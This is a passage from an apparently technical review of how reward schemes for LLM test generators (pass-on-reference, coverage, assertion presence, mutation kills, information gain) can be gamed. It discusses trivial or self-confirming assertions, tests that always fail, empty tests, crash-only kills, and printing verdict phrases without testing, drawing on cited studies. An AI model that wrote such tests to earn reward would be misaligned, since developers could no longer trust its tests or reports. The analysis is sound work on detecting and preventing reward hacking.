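All of these results come from one system and one author, who wrote the code and the tests with help from language models. The same three tests kill all eight recovered mutants, which Canedo describes as one symptom counted eight ways. The experiments are good evidence that self-confirming tests miss faults, but weak evidence about how common such tests are.

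Canedo's tests came from ordinary development, with no reward for passing, so they don't show that training produces self-confirming tests. But training might produce them, because a self-confirming test passes nearly every time, doesn't require the model to predict the expected value, and isn't caught by a rule against `is not None`. Tools could detect many of these tests by tracing which functions supply the expected value, though Canedo found no existing code checker that does so.

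Under a simpler published rule, a test should never compute its expected value. Canedo points out that this rule would flag his own repair. In the `fee` example, it would reject `assert fee(12, True) == (5 + 2 * (12 - 10)) / 2`, which kills M3, M4 and M5. The calculation is harmless because it doesn't call `fee`.

### When the reference is wrong

Now suppose the reference implementation is M4, which doubles the price for members when it should halve it. A generated test that expects the correct price of 4.5 fails and the filter discards it, while the filter keeps a test that expects 18 because it passes. Mutation testing makes this worse because the correct program now counts as a mutant of the faulty one, and the test that expects 18 gets credit for killing it. The `is not None` test passes with either program, so a weak assertion is safe to write even when nobody knows whether the reference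 is right.

Charoosaei and colleagues measured how often this happens. They took 145 past code changes from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas and planted faults in and around the changed functions. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed and that a language model could write a test to detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then saw the old code, the faulty new code and the difference between them, and wrote tests to cover the changed lines. It revised each test until the test passed on the faulty code or the model ran out of turns. The researchers then ran every test on both the faulty version and the correct one.

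| Faulty version | Correct version | Share of tests | Usual filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | 8–17% | keeps it |
| Passes | Passes | 41–70% | keeps it |
| Fails | Passes | 2–5% | discards it |
| Fails | Fails | 16–37% | discards it |

The tests in the first row, which Charoosaei and colleagues call *fault-enforcing*, assert the faulty behaviour. The tests in the third row reveal the fault. The usual filter runs tests only on the faulty version, so it discards every test that reveals the fault. Of the tests it keeps, between 11% and 29% are fault-enforcing, depending on the project. The feedback may have created some of these, because a correct test fails on the faulty code and the model then revises it until it passes.

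In one example from SciPy, the planted fault reverses a check for a missing optimizer, so an ordinary call raises an error. The generated test asserts that the call raises an error. If a developer later corrects the check, this test will fail and make the correction look like a mistake. Charoosaei and colleagues followed the fault-enforcing tests through later changes to the projects, and 83% to 91% of them still enforced their faults at the end.

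These faults are small artificial edits, and the selection excluded any that the existing tests would have caught. The model was also told to cover lines, not to look for bugs. So the percentages don't measure how many generated tests enforce real bugs in practice. The study shows that when a reference has an unnoticed fault, pass-on-reference selects against the tests that would reveal it.

In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) conclude that the four models they tested mainly follow what the code does instead of what it should do. They asked each model whether a given assertion in a Java test was correct. GPT-4o-mini accepted 60% of the correct assertions when the prompt contained the correct code, but 47% when it contained a version with a planted fault. DeepSeek V3's acceptance rate fell from 55% to 39%, and the other two models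 showed smaller drops.

The data fit this conclusion but don't establish it. When the code was faulty, the models also rejected more of the *wrong* assertions, with GPT-4o-mini's share rising from 66% to 78%. Some of the drop could therefore come from a general tendency to reject assertions shown with strange code. The models were also judging assertions in this experiment, and when they wrote their own, the code was always correct. The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 are more direct evidence about writing tests. Charoosaei and colleagues also cite a follow-up study in which generating tests from faulty code cut the share of faults detected from 25% to about 14%. As contrary evidence, they cite Haroon and colleagues, who altered the behaviour of thousands of programs and found that many of the generated tests still matched the original behaviour.

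Models can infer some of the intended behaviour from other clues, such as names. When Konstantinou and colleagues replaced meaningful test and variable names with names like `test0` and `var1`, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy dropped by up to 15 points. Documentation should help for the same reason, but test generators aren't always given any. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) reviews approaches to writing oracles in which 75% of prompts include the program under test, 30% a specification and 20% documentation.

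Recording what a program currently does is still useful for regression testing, which means catching later changes that break the program. In the study by Konstantinou and colleagues, the models' assertions had a mutation score up to 3% higher than those from EvoSuite, an older tool that records current behaviour. But a pass-on-reference reward can't teach a model the difference between recording behaviour and specifying it. A test whose expected output is copied from the reference gets the same reward as one whose expected output is worked out correctly, unless the reference is faulty, in which case only the copied one is rewarded.

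### Rewarding information

Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, propose a reward that gives tests no credit merely for passing. Their system, CoVer, trains a single model to write both programs and tests. For each programming problem, the model writes 16 candidate programs and 32 tests, and the system keeps 16 tests that behave differently from one another where it can. Each problem also comes with trusted tests, and program i's correctness score y_i is the fraction of these it passes.

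A generated test then runs on all 16 programs, which gives a list E of passes and fails. The reward is the *mutual information* between E and y, which measures how much knowing a program's correctness score tells you about whether it passes the test:

I(E; y) = Σ P(e, v) · log( P(e, v) / (P(e) · P(v)) )

Here e is pass or fail, v is a correctness score, and each P is a share of the 16 programs. Mutual information ignores direction, so a test that only bad programs pass would also score well. The reward is therefore zero unless the covariance of E and y is positive, meaning that better programs tend to pass more often than worse ones.

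Nunez and Najafirad prove that a test that every program passes earns no reward. For such a test, P(pass) = 1 and P(pass, v) = P(v), so every fraction in the sum is P(v)/P(v) = 1, and its logarithm is 0. The same proof works for a test that every program fails. Such tests can be a problem for rewards based on kills.

The paper gives an example of two correct tests for a counting problem, where 8 of the 16 programs were correct. All 16 programs passed one test, so its reward was 0. All 8 correct programs and 1 incorrect program passed the other, so its reward was 0.685. Pass-on-reference would accept both tests and would not distinguish between them.

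This removes the safety advantage of vague assertions. In the earlier GRPO group of one weak test and three exact ones, the correct exact test might now earn 0.6. The weak test earns 0 if every candidate program returns a number. The tests that expect 9 and 14.5 also earn 0, because either no program passes them or mostly bad ones do. The mean reward is 0.15, so the weak test has an advantage of −0.15 and the exact tests have an average advantage of +0.05. If some candidate programs crash, though, `is not None` separates them from the rest and can earn a reward.

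The estimate is also rough with so few programs. A test that 9 of 16 programs pass can never score above 0.685, so the test in the example got the maximum even though an incorrect program passed it. If y were only right or wrong, its reward would have been about 0.50. In the extreme case where all 16 programs have different correctness scores, a program's score always determines whether it passed, so every test that 9 programs pass would get 0.685 as long as the covariance was slightly positive. Nunez and Najafirad say that the estimate needs no correction for small samples, which seems optimistic.

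They argue that rewards for passing cause *permissiveness collapse*, in which the model drifts towards trivial tests that accept almost any program. They didn't measure this drift. A direct measurement would count trivial tests, or track how many incorrect programs the tests accept, as training goes on. Instead they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with different rewards and compared how often its *programs* were correct at the first attempt, averaged over five benchmarks:

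| Reward for tests | Correct programs |
|---|---|
| Information gain | 35.9% |
| Passing | 33.9% |
| None (trained only to write programs) | 33.5% |

The model rewarded for information gain scored two points higher than the one rewarded for tests that pass. That gap is larger than the 0.6-point difference between two separate runs of the full method, but something other than trivial tests could explain it. The model rewarded for tests that pass also did no worse than the one that never trained on tests, so if its tests did become trivial, that didn't visibly harm its programs.

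The reward for passing is also unclear. The main text gives a test 1 point if every correct program passes it, which is close to pass-on-reference. An appendix defines the reward as the share of all candidate programs that pass, so accepting wrong programs raises a test's reward. The appendix version would create a much stronger incentive to write trivial tests. Permissiveness collapse is therefore a plausible, well-argued prediction, but nobody has observed it in this experiment.

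The finished model's tests do help distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. On new problems, 4% of programs that passed at most three of its 16 tests were correct, compared with 87% of those that passed all 16. The remaining 13% passed every generated test but were incorrect. One was supposed to copy a list but made two names refer to the same list. It failed four of the eight trusted tests but passed all 16 generated ones, because no generated test copied the list, changed one version and then read the other.

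The method also needs those trusted tests during training. They replace the reference implementation, so a mistake in them would distort the reward much as a bug in the reference would.

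## Rewarding coverage: tests that run code without checking it

Both `fee` suites have 100% line coverage, so a model trained on coverage gains nothing by changing `is not None` to `== 4.5`.

A designer can count coverage only when the tests pass on the reference implementation. This stops wrong tests from earning a reward, but the expected reward for a test is then

expected reward = chance of passing × share of lines covered

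The call `fee(12, True)` runs seven of the function's eight lines regardless of what the test asserts. With the invented pass rates used earlier, 95% for weak assertions and 50% for exact ones, the weak test earns an average reward of 0.83 and the exact test earns 0.44. So a coverage reward with this condition favours weak assertions, just as a reward for passing does.

Dropping the condition removes most, but not all, of this bias. Python ends a test at the first failed assertion, so a wrong expected value near the top keeps later calls from running and lowers coverage, a risk that vague assertions don't carry.

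A coverage reward can improve a model's choice of inputs. A model that only tests `fee(5, False)` gets a higher reward if it adds tests for a heavy parcel, a member and a weight of zero, and tests need such inputs to find faults in those branches. Whether better inputs detect more faults depends on where the checks come from.

### PyTester

In *PyTester*, Takerngsaksiri, Charakorn and colleagues (2024) trained a model of the same name partly on coverage, and its tests became better at detecting faults. The model writes tests from a description of a program, before the program exists. They fine-tuned CodeT5-large, a small code model with 770 million parameters, on tests from APPS, a collection of programming-contest problems. Then they trained it with PPO and a KL penalty.

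The reward can include three kinds of feedback. Syntax feedback is +2 if the output is valid Python and −2 if it isn't. Executability feedback is +2 if every assertion passes on the reference implementation, with penalties for runtime errors and failed assertions. The coverage reward is

coverage reward = 2 × share of lines covered, if the output is valid, runs and passes; otherwise 0

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues trained seven versions with different combinations and evaluated them on 3,259 APPS problems. An output usually contains several tests and counts as passing only if all of them pass.

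| Model | Outputs that pass | Line coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 35.6% | 34.4% | 26.9% |
| Syntax | 82.7% | 79.5% | 61.0% |
| Executability | 75.7% | 73.0% | 56.3% |
| Coverage | 86.9% | 82.0% | 56.5% |
| Syntax + executability | 83.5% | 80.3% | 61.3% |
| Syntax + coverage | 84.4% | 81.0% | 61.5% |
| Executability + coverage | 67.8% | 65.4% | 51.0% |
| All three | 81.7% | 78.3% | 58.8% |
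| GPT-3.5 (not trained on these rewards) | 79.2% | 75.1% | 54.3% |

The version with syntax and coverage rewards was chosen as the final PyTester because it had the best balance of coverage and mutation score. It achieved an 84% pass rate, 80% coverage (rounded down) and a 61% mutation score. It beat GPT-3.5, a far larger model, on all three measures, and more than doubled the mutation score of the fine-tuned model it started from. This is good evidence that a coverage reward doesn't have to reduce fault detection.

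The task format helps explain why. Every prompt ends with the word `assert`, so the model can hardly write a call without a check. It had also just been fine-tuned on tests that compare a result with an exact value. The model therefore already writes exact assertions, and training with the reward mostly has to make them correct.

The coverage reward seems to have added little, since the syntax reward alone gave a mutation score of 61.0%. Part of the improvement came from tidier output. Before PPO, the model often repeated itself and broke off in the middle of an assertion, and only 65% of its outputs were valid Python. With only the first three tests from each model, the mutation score was 40% before PPO and 60% after.

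PyTester may also have learned to write only a few low-risk tests. In an example from the paper, the fine-tuned model writes more than a dozen assertions and leaves the last one unfinished, while PyTester writes three and stops. Those three use the strings `aa`, `koko` and `murat`. GPT-3.5, Copilot and StarCoder test the same strings, which suggests that the strings come from the sample cases that contest problems usually include. Cutting PyTester's outputs to three tests barely changes any of its scores, so it probably seldom writes many more than three.

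The coverage-only version looks more like a gamed reward. It had the highest pass rate and coverage of the seven, but its mutation score was 4.5 points below that of the syntax-only version. If failing outputs score zero on coverage and mutation, which fits the figures, dividing each score by the pass rate gives the average for passing outputs. These averages are 94% coverage and a 65% mutation score for the coverage-only version, compared with 96% and 74% for the syntax-only version. The coverage reward apparently worked as a reward for passing, since the model passed more often but its passing tests ran slightly less code and caught clearly fewer faults.

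This comparison uses only one training run per reward, and the runs differ in ways that the rewards don't explain. For example, the version with executability and coverage rewards had two incentives to pass, yet it had the lowest pass rate of the seven.

A second hint comes from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems that PyTester didn't train on.

| Model on HumanEval | Outputs that pass | Line coverage | Mutation score |
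|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 68.9% | 68.0% | 49.8% |
| PyTester | 83.5% | 80.1% | 48.7% |
| StarCoder | 78.1% | 77.3% | 63.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 89.5% | 88.4% | 69.6% |
| Pynguin | 83.5% | 82.9% | 25.6% |

The first two rows compare the same model before and after PPO. Coverage rose by 12 points, and the mutation score fell slightly. By the same division, the share of mutants killed by the average passing output fell from about 72% to about 58%. The newly passing outputs may belong to harder problems, but they should still have raised the overall mutation score unless tests for other problems became weaker. PPO also included a syntax reward, so the result can't be attributed to the coverage reward alone.

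PyTester also loses its lead over GPT-3.5 here. On MBPP, another set of short problems, its mutation score was 6%, compared with 22% for GPT-3.5. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues point out that both sets have much shorter descriptions than APPS, so PyTester beats GPT-3.5 only on the kind of problem it was trained on.

Pynguin, in the last row, is an older tool that uses no language model. It reads the program and searches for tests with high coverage. It covered more lines than StarCoder but killed fewer than half as many mutants, which shows how far coverage and mutation scores can diverge when a tool optimises for coverage.

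### CovR: coverage with a separate oracle

A reward for coverage alone makes more sense if something else does the checking. *CovR* (Abdelatty, Nouh and Reda, 2026) trains models to test computer hardware. Engineers describe a circuit in a language such as Verilog and simulate it before manufacturing. A *testbench* is a program that feeds inputs to the simulated circuit.

The training starts with supervised fine-tuning on 16,514 examples and continues with GRPO, using eight testbenches per circuit. The reward for each testbench is

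reward = F × (0.02 + C × (0.13 + 0.85 × coverage))

F is 1 if the output has the right format, and C is 1 if the testbench compiles and runs. Each is 0 otherwise. A working testbench with 60% coverage earns 0.02 + 0.13 + 0.51 = 0.66.

This formula doesn't reward checking, so a testbench that ignores all of the circuit's outputs can earn the full reward of 1. Abdelatty and colleagues intend this, because their testbenches only supply inputs. They also converted testbenches from earlier datasets to an inputs-only form. A separate model of the circuit, derived from its specification, serves as the oracle and provides the expected outputs.

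As with PyTester, much of the gain in coverage came from producing more tests that run at all. On one pair of benchmarks, GRPO raised the average coverage of a 4-billion-parameter model's first attempt from 71% to 87%, with failed testbenches counted as zero. The share of testbenches that ran rose from 78% to 91%. Among those that ran, average coverage increased only from about 92% to 95%.

Abdelatty and colleagues then connected a trained model to CorrectBench and PRO-V-R1, two complete verification systems in which a language model writes the oracle. They planted ten faults in each circuit and measured how often a system caught all ten.

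| System and benchmark | Coverage, before → after | Caught all ten faults, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CorrectBench, VerilogEval + RTLLM | 20.8% → 43.1% | 6.9% → 9.4% |
| CorrectBench, CVDP | 1.4% → 25.6% | 1.2% → 0.0% |
| PRO-V-R1, VerilogEval + RTLLM | 67.2% → 79.3% | 28.6% → 32.0% |
| PRO-V-R1, CVDP | 38.2% → 55.4% | 1.2% → 1.2% |

Coverage rose by 12 to 24 points, with an average of 19, but the share of perfect results rose by only 1.2 points on average. Going from five detected faults to nine counts as no improvement on the second measure, so it could miss a real gain.

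The oracles are a likely bottleneck, since better inputs can't fix a bad oracle. With the new inputs, the share of systems that accepted the *correct* circuit fell by 4.5 points on average, although it rose in one of the four comparisons. Abdelatty and colleagues interpret the fall as good news, arguing that more varied inputs exposed mistakes in the generated oracles, and they give an example.

Most unit test generators don't have a separate oracle. The same model has to choose the call `fee(12, True)` and work out the expected result, 4.5, but a coverage reward scores only the choice of call.

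### Rewarding the presence of an assertion

The obvious fix is to reward tests for containing an assertion. Steenhoek and colleagues did this for C#, and also rewarded several other properties. Without running the test, their static analyser parses it into a syntax tree and searches the tree for an assertion, a call to the method under test, comments, a descriptive name, identical assertions in a row, and conditional logic or exception handling.

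For a single property, a test gets −1 if its syntax is wrong, 0 if its syntax is right but the property is missing, and 1 if it has both. For several properties, the points add up. Applied to Python versions of the `fee` tests, the rule gives these rewards:

| Test | Reward for an assertion | Reward for an assertion and a call to `fee` |
|---|---|---|
| `assert fee(12, True` (missing bracket) | −1 | −1 |
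| `fee(12, True)` | 0 | 1 |
| `assert True` | 1 | 1 |
| `assert fee(12, True) is not None` | 1 | 2 |
| `assert fee(12, True) == 4.5` | 1 | 2 |
| `assert fee(12, True) == 9` (wrong price) | 1 | 2 |

The reward rules out tests that call the code without an assertion, but a trivial or wrong assertion scores as well as a good one. The rule against exception handling would be more useful here because it would reject the weak suite's second test, which suppresses the ValueError with `try` and `except`.

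For the PPO reward, Steenhoek and colleagues used a learned scorer's predictions of these points. They trained the scorer to minimise the squared difference between its prediction and the analyser's score. They say a learned scorer can combine several properties, can rate broken code that the analyser can't parse, and could later learn from human ratings. They measured the finished models with the analyser itself, so a model would not score well merely by fooling the scorer.

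Before training, Codex often left out the basics. Steenhoek and colleagues had it write 100 tests for each of 62,103 methods, and 31% of the tests had no assertion while 37% never called the method under test. (One passage of the paper swaps these two figures, but the introduction and the table of results agree.)

Rewarding assertions worked in the narrow sense that most tests contained one. With that reward alone, the share was 92.8% for new methods. When Steenhoek and colleagues combined rewards, or trained on them one after another, it ranged from 88.0% to 98.1%. Their best overall model included an assertion in 96.5% of its tests, even though it was rewarded only for calling the method and avoiding conditional logic and exception handling. They suggest this happened because a third of the calls in their data were already inside assertions, so the learned scorer gave higher scores to both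 calls and assertions.

Rewarding more properties at once didn't reliably produce better tests. The model rewarded for assertions, method calls and simple structure together included an assertion in 88.0% of its tests and a method call in only 76.1%. Training on each property separately gave higher figures for both. Steenhoek and colleagues suspect that the model settled on a style with a fairly high reward and stopped exploring alternatives.

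### How the training degenerated

Besides the repetitive and empty tests that came from applying PPO directly to Codex, Steenhoek and colleagues saw some models collapse during training to a narrow range of outputs, such as empty test methods. Other models neglected every property except the one in the reward.

The reward table could explain the empty tests. An empty test has valid syntax, so it gets 0 under the assertion reward, while a longer test with a syntax error gets −1. Under a reward for avoiding duplicate assertions, an empty test would get the full reward because it has no assertions to duplicate. The paper doesn't link the empty tests to a particular reward, so this explanation is a guess.

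These failures are among the clearest cases of gaming observed in a trained test generator, but Steenhoek and colleagues don't say how often they occurred. Repetition is also an ambiguous sign, because Codex repeated assertions and comments before any training, often until it ran out of space, and Steenhoek and colleagues had to discourage repeated words when sampling from it. Empty tests made up only 0.3% of Codex's output before training, so a collapse to empty tests is harder to attribute to the starting model.

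Besides fine-tuning on the golden set before PPO, Steenhoek and colleagues changed how they picked the final model from the checkpoints, the intermediate versions saved during training. According to an appendix, they had each checkpoint write tests for methods outside the training data, added up the frequencies of all the good properties, subtracted those of the bad ones, and kept the checkpoint with the highest total. A model that does poorly on unrewarded properties scores badly on this total even if its reward is excellent. The main text instead describes stopping training based on the learned scorer's prediction, which wouldn't provide the same protection.

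They also balanced the learned scorer's training data. Codex's tests contained far more examples of some properties than of others, which biased the scorer. Removing some of the common cases made PPO work better.

All these safeguards still depend on syntax. Steenhoek and colleagues left checking compilation, passing and coverage to future work. Their results therefore show that the trained model usually writes an assertion, but not whether the expected value is right or the assertion would catch a fault. A model could replace bare calls with `is not None` assertions throughout and look just as successful.

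### How common missing assertions are without this training

The 31% figure comes from an old model that continued a file of C# code. Steenhoek and colleagues cite a similar study of Codex in Java, where 21% of the tests had no assertion. Newer models seem to omit assertions much less often.

*Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models* (Alves, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) studied tests written by GPT-4o, Amazon Q and Llama 3.3. For each HumanEval problem, each model wrote one set of tests from the code and another from a description. Two tools then checked the tests for *test smells*, which are signs of poor test design such as duplicate assertions or unrelated tests grouped together.

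Only about 19 of the 512 smells the tools reported (3.7%) were tests without assertions, and all of them came from Amazon Q. Most were in files with indentation errors, where the model had started a test function but not completed it. They look more like broken output than tests deliberately written to run code without checking it.

Another 7% of the smells, about 36, were "suboptimal assertions". GPT-4o wrote nearly all of them, mostly when it saw a description without the code. The tool searches for a fixed list of discouraged assertion forms, so this count may differ from the number of trivial assertions. The percentages are shares of the detected smells, not of all tests, so they can't be compared directly with the 31% for Codex. HumanEval's functions are also easier to test than methods from real projects.

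Wrong expectations were a bigger problem in this study. When Alves and colleagues ran the tests, they found 151 errors, 65% of which were failed assertions. Rewarding models like these for including an assertion would improve them little. The reward would mainly be useful for keeping them from learning to drop assertions, which might happen if they were trained on some other score.

### Giving coverage no weight

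Huang and colleagues go further and leave coverage out of their reward, which combines passing with mutation score. They argue that coverage is closely correlated with mutation score but weaker, and that rewarding it "invites gaming via assertions like f(x) is not None".

The `fee` suites show how this could happen. Suppose the weights are 0.2 for passing tests, 0.4 for coverage and 0.4 for mutation score, and coverage counts only lines that passing tests run. If coverage had no weight, the mutation score would have a weight of 0.8.

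| Suite | Reward without coverage | Reward with coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Strong, correct price | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Strong, wrong price | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Without coverage in the reward, the strong suite scores higher even if the model gets the price wrong, because the suite's other test still kills two mutants. Adding coverage makes a wrong price lose much more reward, and the weak suite gets most of its reward for running code. The strong suite then scores higher on average only if the model predicts the price correctly more than 56% of the time. Accuracy in the UTGen experiments was 57% for GPT-4o and 40% for Llama 3.1 8B. At those rates, the reward would barely favour the strong suite for GPT-4o, and Llama would learn to write the weak one.

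These weights are invented. A smaller weight on coverage would do less damage and might even help early in training. If none of the suites in a group kills a mutant, they all get the same mutation score, but the coverage term can still give a higher reward to the one that runs more of the program.

The results give some support to the argument that coverage is redundant. A test can kill a mutant only if it runs the changed line, so rewarding kills also rewards running code. On Huang and colleagues' main benchmark, statement coverage rose from 22% to 63% with no reward for coverage, though part of that increase came from more tests passing.

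Huang and colleagues predict that models will game a coverage reward, but the experiments they set out vary other parts of the reward, and none compares the same training with and without a weight on coverage. The coverage-only version of PyTester is closer to a direct test. Its result is in the direction they expect, but it comes from a single run, and the prompts forced the model to write assertions.

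### Checked coverage

Another option is to change what counts as covered. Schuler and Zeller (2011), in *Assessing Oracle Quality with Checked Coverage*, proposed counting a statement only if it affects something that the test checks. Their method records a test run and works backwards from each assertion. It marks the statements that produced the checked value, then the statements that produced *their* inputs, and so on. It also marks the conditions that decided whether those statements ran. This set is called a *dynamic backward slice*, and

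checked coverage = statements in the slice of at least one assertion / all statements that the tests could run

A bare call to `fee(12, True)` has a line coverage of seven out of eight and a checked coverage of zero. Adding `assert True` after the call changes neither figure, because nothing in `fee` affects that assertion. The second test would earn a reward for containing an assertion, but not one based on checked coverage.

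Schuler and Zeller tested checked coverage on seven open-source Java projects by removing assertions from the existing tests. It fell even more sharply than the mutation score. One reason is that tests without assertions still kill mutants that cause a crash. Checked coverage also doesn't require a run for every mutant, although recording all the dependencies in a run is slow.

It helps much less with trivial assertions, however. In `assert fee(12, True) is not None`, the checked value is the price, which depends on every line that computed it, so the slice is the same as for `== 4.5`. The self-confirming test `assert fee(12, True) == fee(12, True)` also gets full credit for those lines. The weak suite loses credit only for the `raise` line, because its second test has no assertion. A tool that recognised only `assert` statements would also give the strong suite no credit for using `pytest.raises`,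 so even that deduction needs care.

Checked coverage does better when a function returns an object with several fields. If `fee` returned a receipt, `receipt is not None` would depend on the code that created the receipt, but not on the arithmetic that computed its price. A model trained on checked coverage would then get more reward for asserting something about the price, even if only that it is not None.

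## Rewarding killed mutants: crashes, always-failing tests and easy faults

Checked coverage gives credit to `assert fee(12, True) is not None` because the price depends on the lines that computed it. Mutation testing is more direct because it changes one of those lines and reruns the test. *Covered Is Not Checked* (Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain, 2026) compared the two approaches on open-source Java projects by forcing one branch at a time to go the other way. For 19% of the branch outcomes that checked coverage counted as checked, no test failed.

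A reward for kills is therefore harder to earn with weak assertions than a reward for coverage. On the `fee` function, the weak suite kills one mutant and the strong suite kills five. But a mutation tool only records that a test failed, and a test can fail without comparing a result with the right answer, either because it fails on every program or because the mutant crashes. A generator could also learn which small edits the tool makes and write tests that detect only those edits.

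### Tests that fail on every program

The test `assert fee(12, True) == 9` asserts the wrong price. It fails on all six mutants, including M2, the equivalent mutant that no valid test can kill. A scorer that ran tests only on the mutants would give it 6 out of 6, one more than the strong suite. `assert False` would get the same score. An empty file might too, because pytest exits with an error code when it finds no tests, and some scorers check only the exit code.

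The remedy is a *pass gate*, which counts a kill only if the same test passes on the reference implementation. The usual definition of a kill includes this condition, but the scoring program has to enforce it. A missing gate would also explain why Hua and colleagues reported an oddly high mutation score for a model whose tests mostly failed.

A gate can apply to each test or to the whole suite. Chang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Test vs Mutant*, apply it to each test. In their system, a suite T kills mutant m of program P if

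Fail(T, m) \ Fail(T, P) ≠ ∅

where Fail(T, x) is the set of tests that fail on program x, and the backslash removes the tests that already fail on the original. If the strong suite expected a price of 9, its price test would count for nothing, but its other test would still kill M1 and M6.

A gate on the whole suite would credit a suite with no kills if any of its tests were wrong. This is simpler, but it penalises long suites. If each test is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, a suite of ten passes 35% of the time. A model could then raise its reward by writing fewer, safer tests.

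### GRPO with State Mutations

Kochar, Pinckney and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO with State Mutations*, use the stricter gate to train a model to test circuit designs. The model reads a description of a circuit and code for it that contains a planted fault. It then writes a test plan with inputs and expected outputs. A larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, turns the plan into a testbench, which runs on the correct design and on mutants. The reward is

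R = r_o + w_m · r_m + r_j + r_c

- r_o is 1 if the correct design passes, and 0 otherwise.
- r_m is the share of mutants that fail.
- r_j is 0.8 if another language model approves of the plan, and 0 otherwise.
- r_c is 0.2 if the plan contains no non-English characters, and 0 otherwise.
- w_m is the gate, which is 1 if r_o is 1, and 0 otherwise.

Kochar and colleagues say that the gate is there to prevent reward hacking. Its effect is easy to see for plans that get full marks on r_j and r_c:

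| Test plan | Reward without the gate | Reward with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on every design | 2 | 1 |
| Passes on the correct design, catches no mutants | 2 | 2 |
| Passes on the correct design, catches half the mutants | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Without the gate, a plan with wrong expected outputs would score the same as a correct plan that catches nothing. The gate prevents this, but the useless correct plan still gets two of the three points.

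The method is named for a change in how GRPO forms its groups. The eight plans in a group respond to versions of the circuit with different planted faults, rather than all responding to the same prompt as usual. Their rewards therefore vary more, and fewer groups provide no learning signal.

Kochar and colleagues tested the models on 1,500 faulty designs. A plan counts as catching the fault only if the correct design also passes it, so dividing the second column below by the first gives the share of passing plans that catch the fault.

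| Model | Correct design passes | Catches the fault | Share of passing plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-parameter model, before training | 15.7% | 6.7% | 43% |
| After fine-tuning | 18.2% | 7.5% | 41% |
| After fine-tuning and ordinary GRPO | 27.2% | 10.5% | 39% |
| After fine-tuning and GRPO with State Mutations | 33.3% | 13.9% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.7% | 10.1% | 47% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.6% | 10.6% | 51% |

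Training doubled the share of plans that catch the fault, entirely because more plans passed. The last column hardly moved, though it should have fallen if the reward had pushed the model towards trivial plans, so these results show no sign of gaming. Without a comparison to training without the gate, we can't tell how much the gate helped.

Kochar and colleagues did see a trained model gaming its setup, but the loophole was in the training formula and had nothing to do with mutants. With a token-level loss, which gives every token in a group the same weight, the model wrote mostly short, uninformative plans and an occasional good one. A likely reason is that a short bad plan contains few tokens to penalise. Turning this loss off helped.

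The testbench reports its result by printing fixed phrases such as `FAILED_MUTATED`, so a model that wrote its own testbench could learn to print the right phrases without testing anything. The setup also guards against this, because the trained model writes only the plan and never sees the instructions that the larger model receives.

### Crash kills

The bare call `fee(12, True)` passes on the reference implementation, so it gets through the gate, and it kills M5 without an assertion. A standard model used in *Leveraging Propagated Infection to Crossfire Mutants* (Du, Palepu and Jones, 2024) explains why. To detect a fault, a test normally has to run the faulty code, the fault has to corrupt some value, the corrupted value has to reach the test, and an assertion has to reveal it. A crash makes the assertion unnecessary because the error itself ends the test.

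Mutation tools usually count such kills. PIT, a widely used tool for Java, treats an unexpected exception as a kill, just like a failed assertion. It also counts a mutant as detected if the tests run out of time or memory. cosmic-ray, a tool for Python, runs the project's test command and reads the exit code. Zero means the mutant survived, and any other code means the tests killed it. A timeout also counts as a kill. A test without assertions can trigger a timeout, typically by running a loop that the mutation has made endless.

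Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, describes a similar mistake in his own work. He was testing whether a program rejected forged evidence files, and one of his tools scored any nonzero exit code as a correct rejection, so it would have counted a crash as a success.

Crash kills have some value, because real bugs also cause crashes. Chang and colleagues describe a bug in JFreeChart, a Java charting library, that raises an error when a block is wider than the space available. A test with no assertions would expose it if it called the code with the right input. But some mutants crash on almost any input. A test can kill those just by running the changed line, so for them the mutation reward works like a coverage reward.

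### Stripping the assertions

Anyone with a mutation tool can measure how many kills depend on assertions:

1. Take the tests that pass on the reference implementation and record which mutants they kill.
2. Replace each assertion with the calls inside it, so that `assert fee(12, True) == 4.5` becomes `fee(12, True)`. Replace `pytest.raises` with code that ignores the expected error.
3. Run the mutants again and compute

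share remaining = kills without assertions / kills with assertions

| Suite | Kills with assertions | Kills without assertions | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 (M5) | 1 (M5) | 100% |
| Strong | 5 (M1, M3, M4, M5, M6) | 1 (M5) | 20% |

Deleting the whole assertion line would be a mistake, because it would also delete the call to `fee` and make the share zero for both suites.

This share can be higher than the share of kills that come only from crashes, because a mutant that crashes one test and fails an assertion in another still counts as killed after the assertions are removed. Rahman and colleagues' tool labels each detection as an assertion failure or a crash. Labeling every failing test this way would give the crash-only share directly.

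Researchers could check whether a kill reward teaches a test generator to rely on crashes by removing the assertions from tests it wrote before and after training, then comparing the share of mutant kills that remain in each set.

Assertions matter in ordinary project tests. When Rahman and colleagues weakened the assertions step by step, the tests detected fewer independent faults in every project. Du and colleagues studied mutants that survived the developers' tests in ten Java programs. Up to 84% of these survivors could be detected by adding an assertion to an existing test, because the corrupted value had already reached the test but nothing checked it.

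Rahman and colleagues found more need for new inputs than Du and colleagues did. Among their surviving mutants, 53% never changed the path any test took, so a stronger assertion couldn't have detected them. The two studies use different mutants, and Du and colleagues allow assertions on any memory the test can reach. Their 84% is also a maximum, not an average. A generator can gain kills honestly by improving its inputs, its assertions or both.

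A low remaining share doesn't prove that the assertions are good. If a mutant drops the line `return cost`, the function returns `None` and `assert fee(12, True) is not None` fails, which kills the mutant. This kill disappears when the assertions are stripped, so the test appears to check the result even though it would accept any price.

### Oracle Strength

Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, exclude crash kills from the score. Their *Oracle Strength* starts from the results a function can produce, namely its return values and the exceptions it throws. For each one, they plant a fault that changes that result. They negate a boolean, for example, add 1 to an integer, or replace an empty list with a list of one element. The score is then

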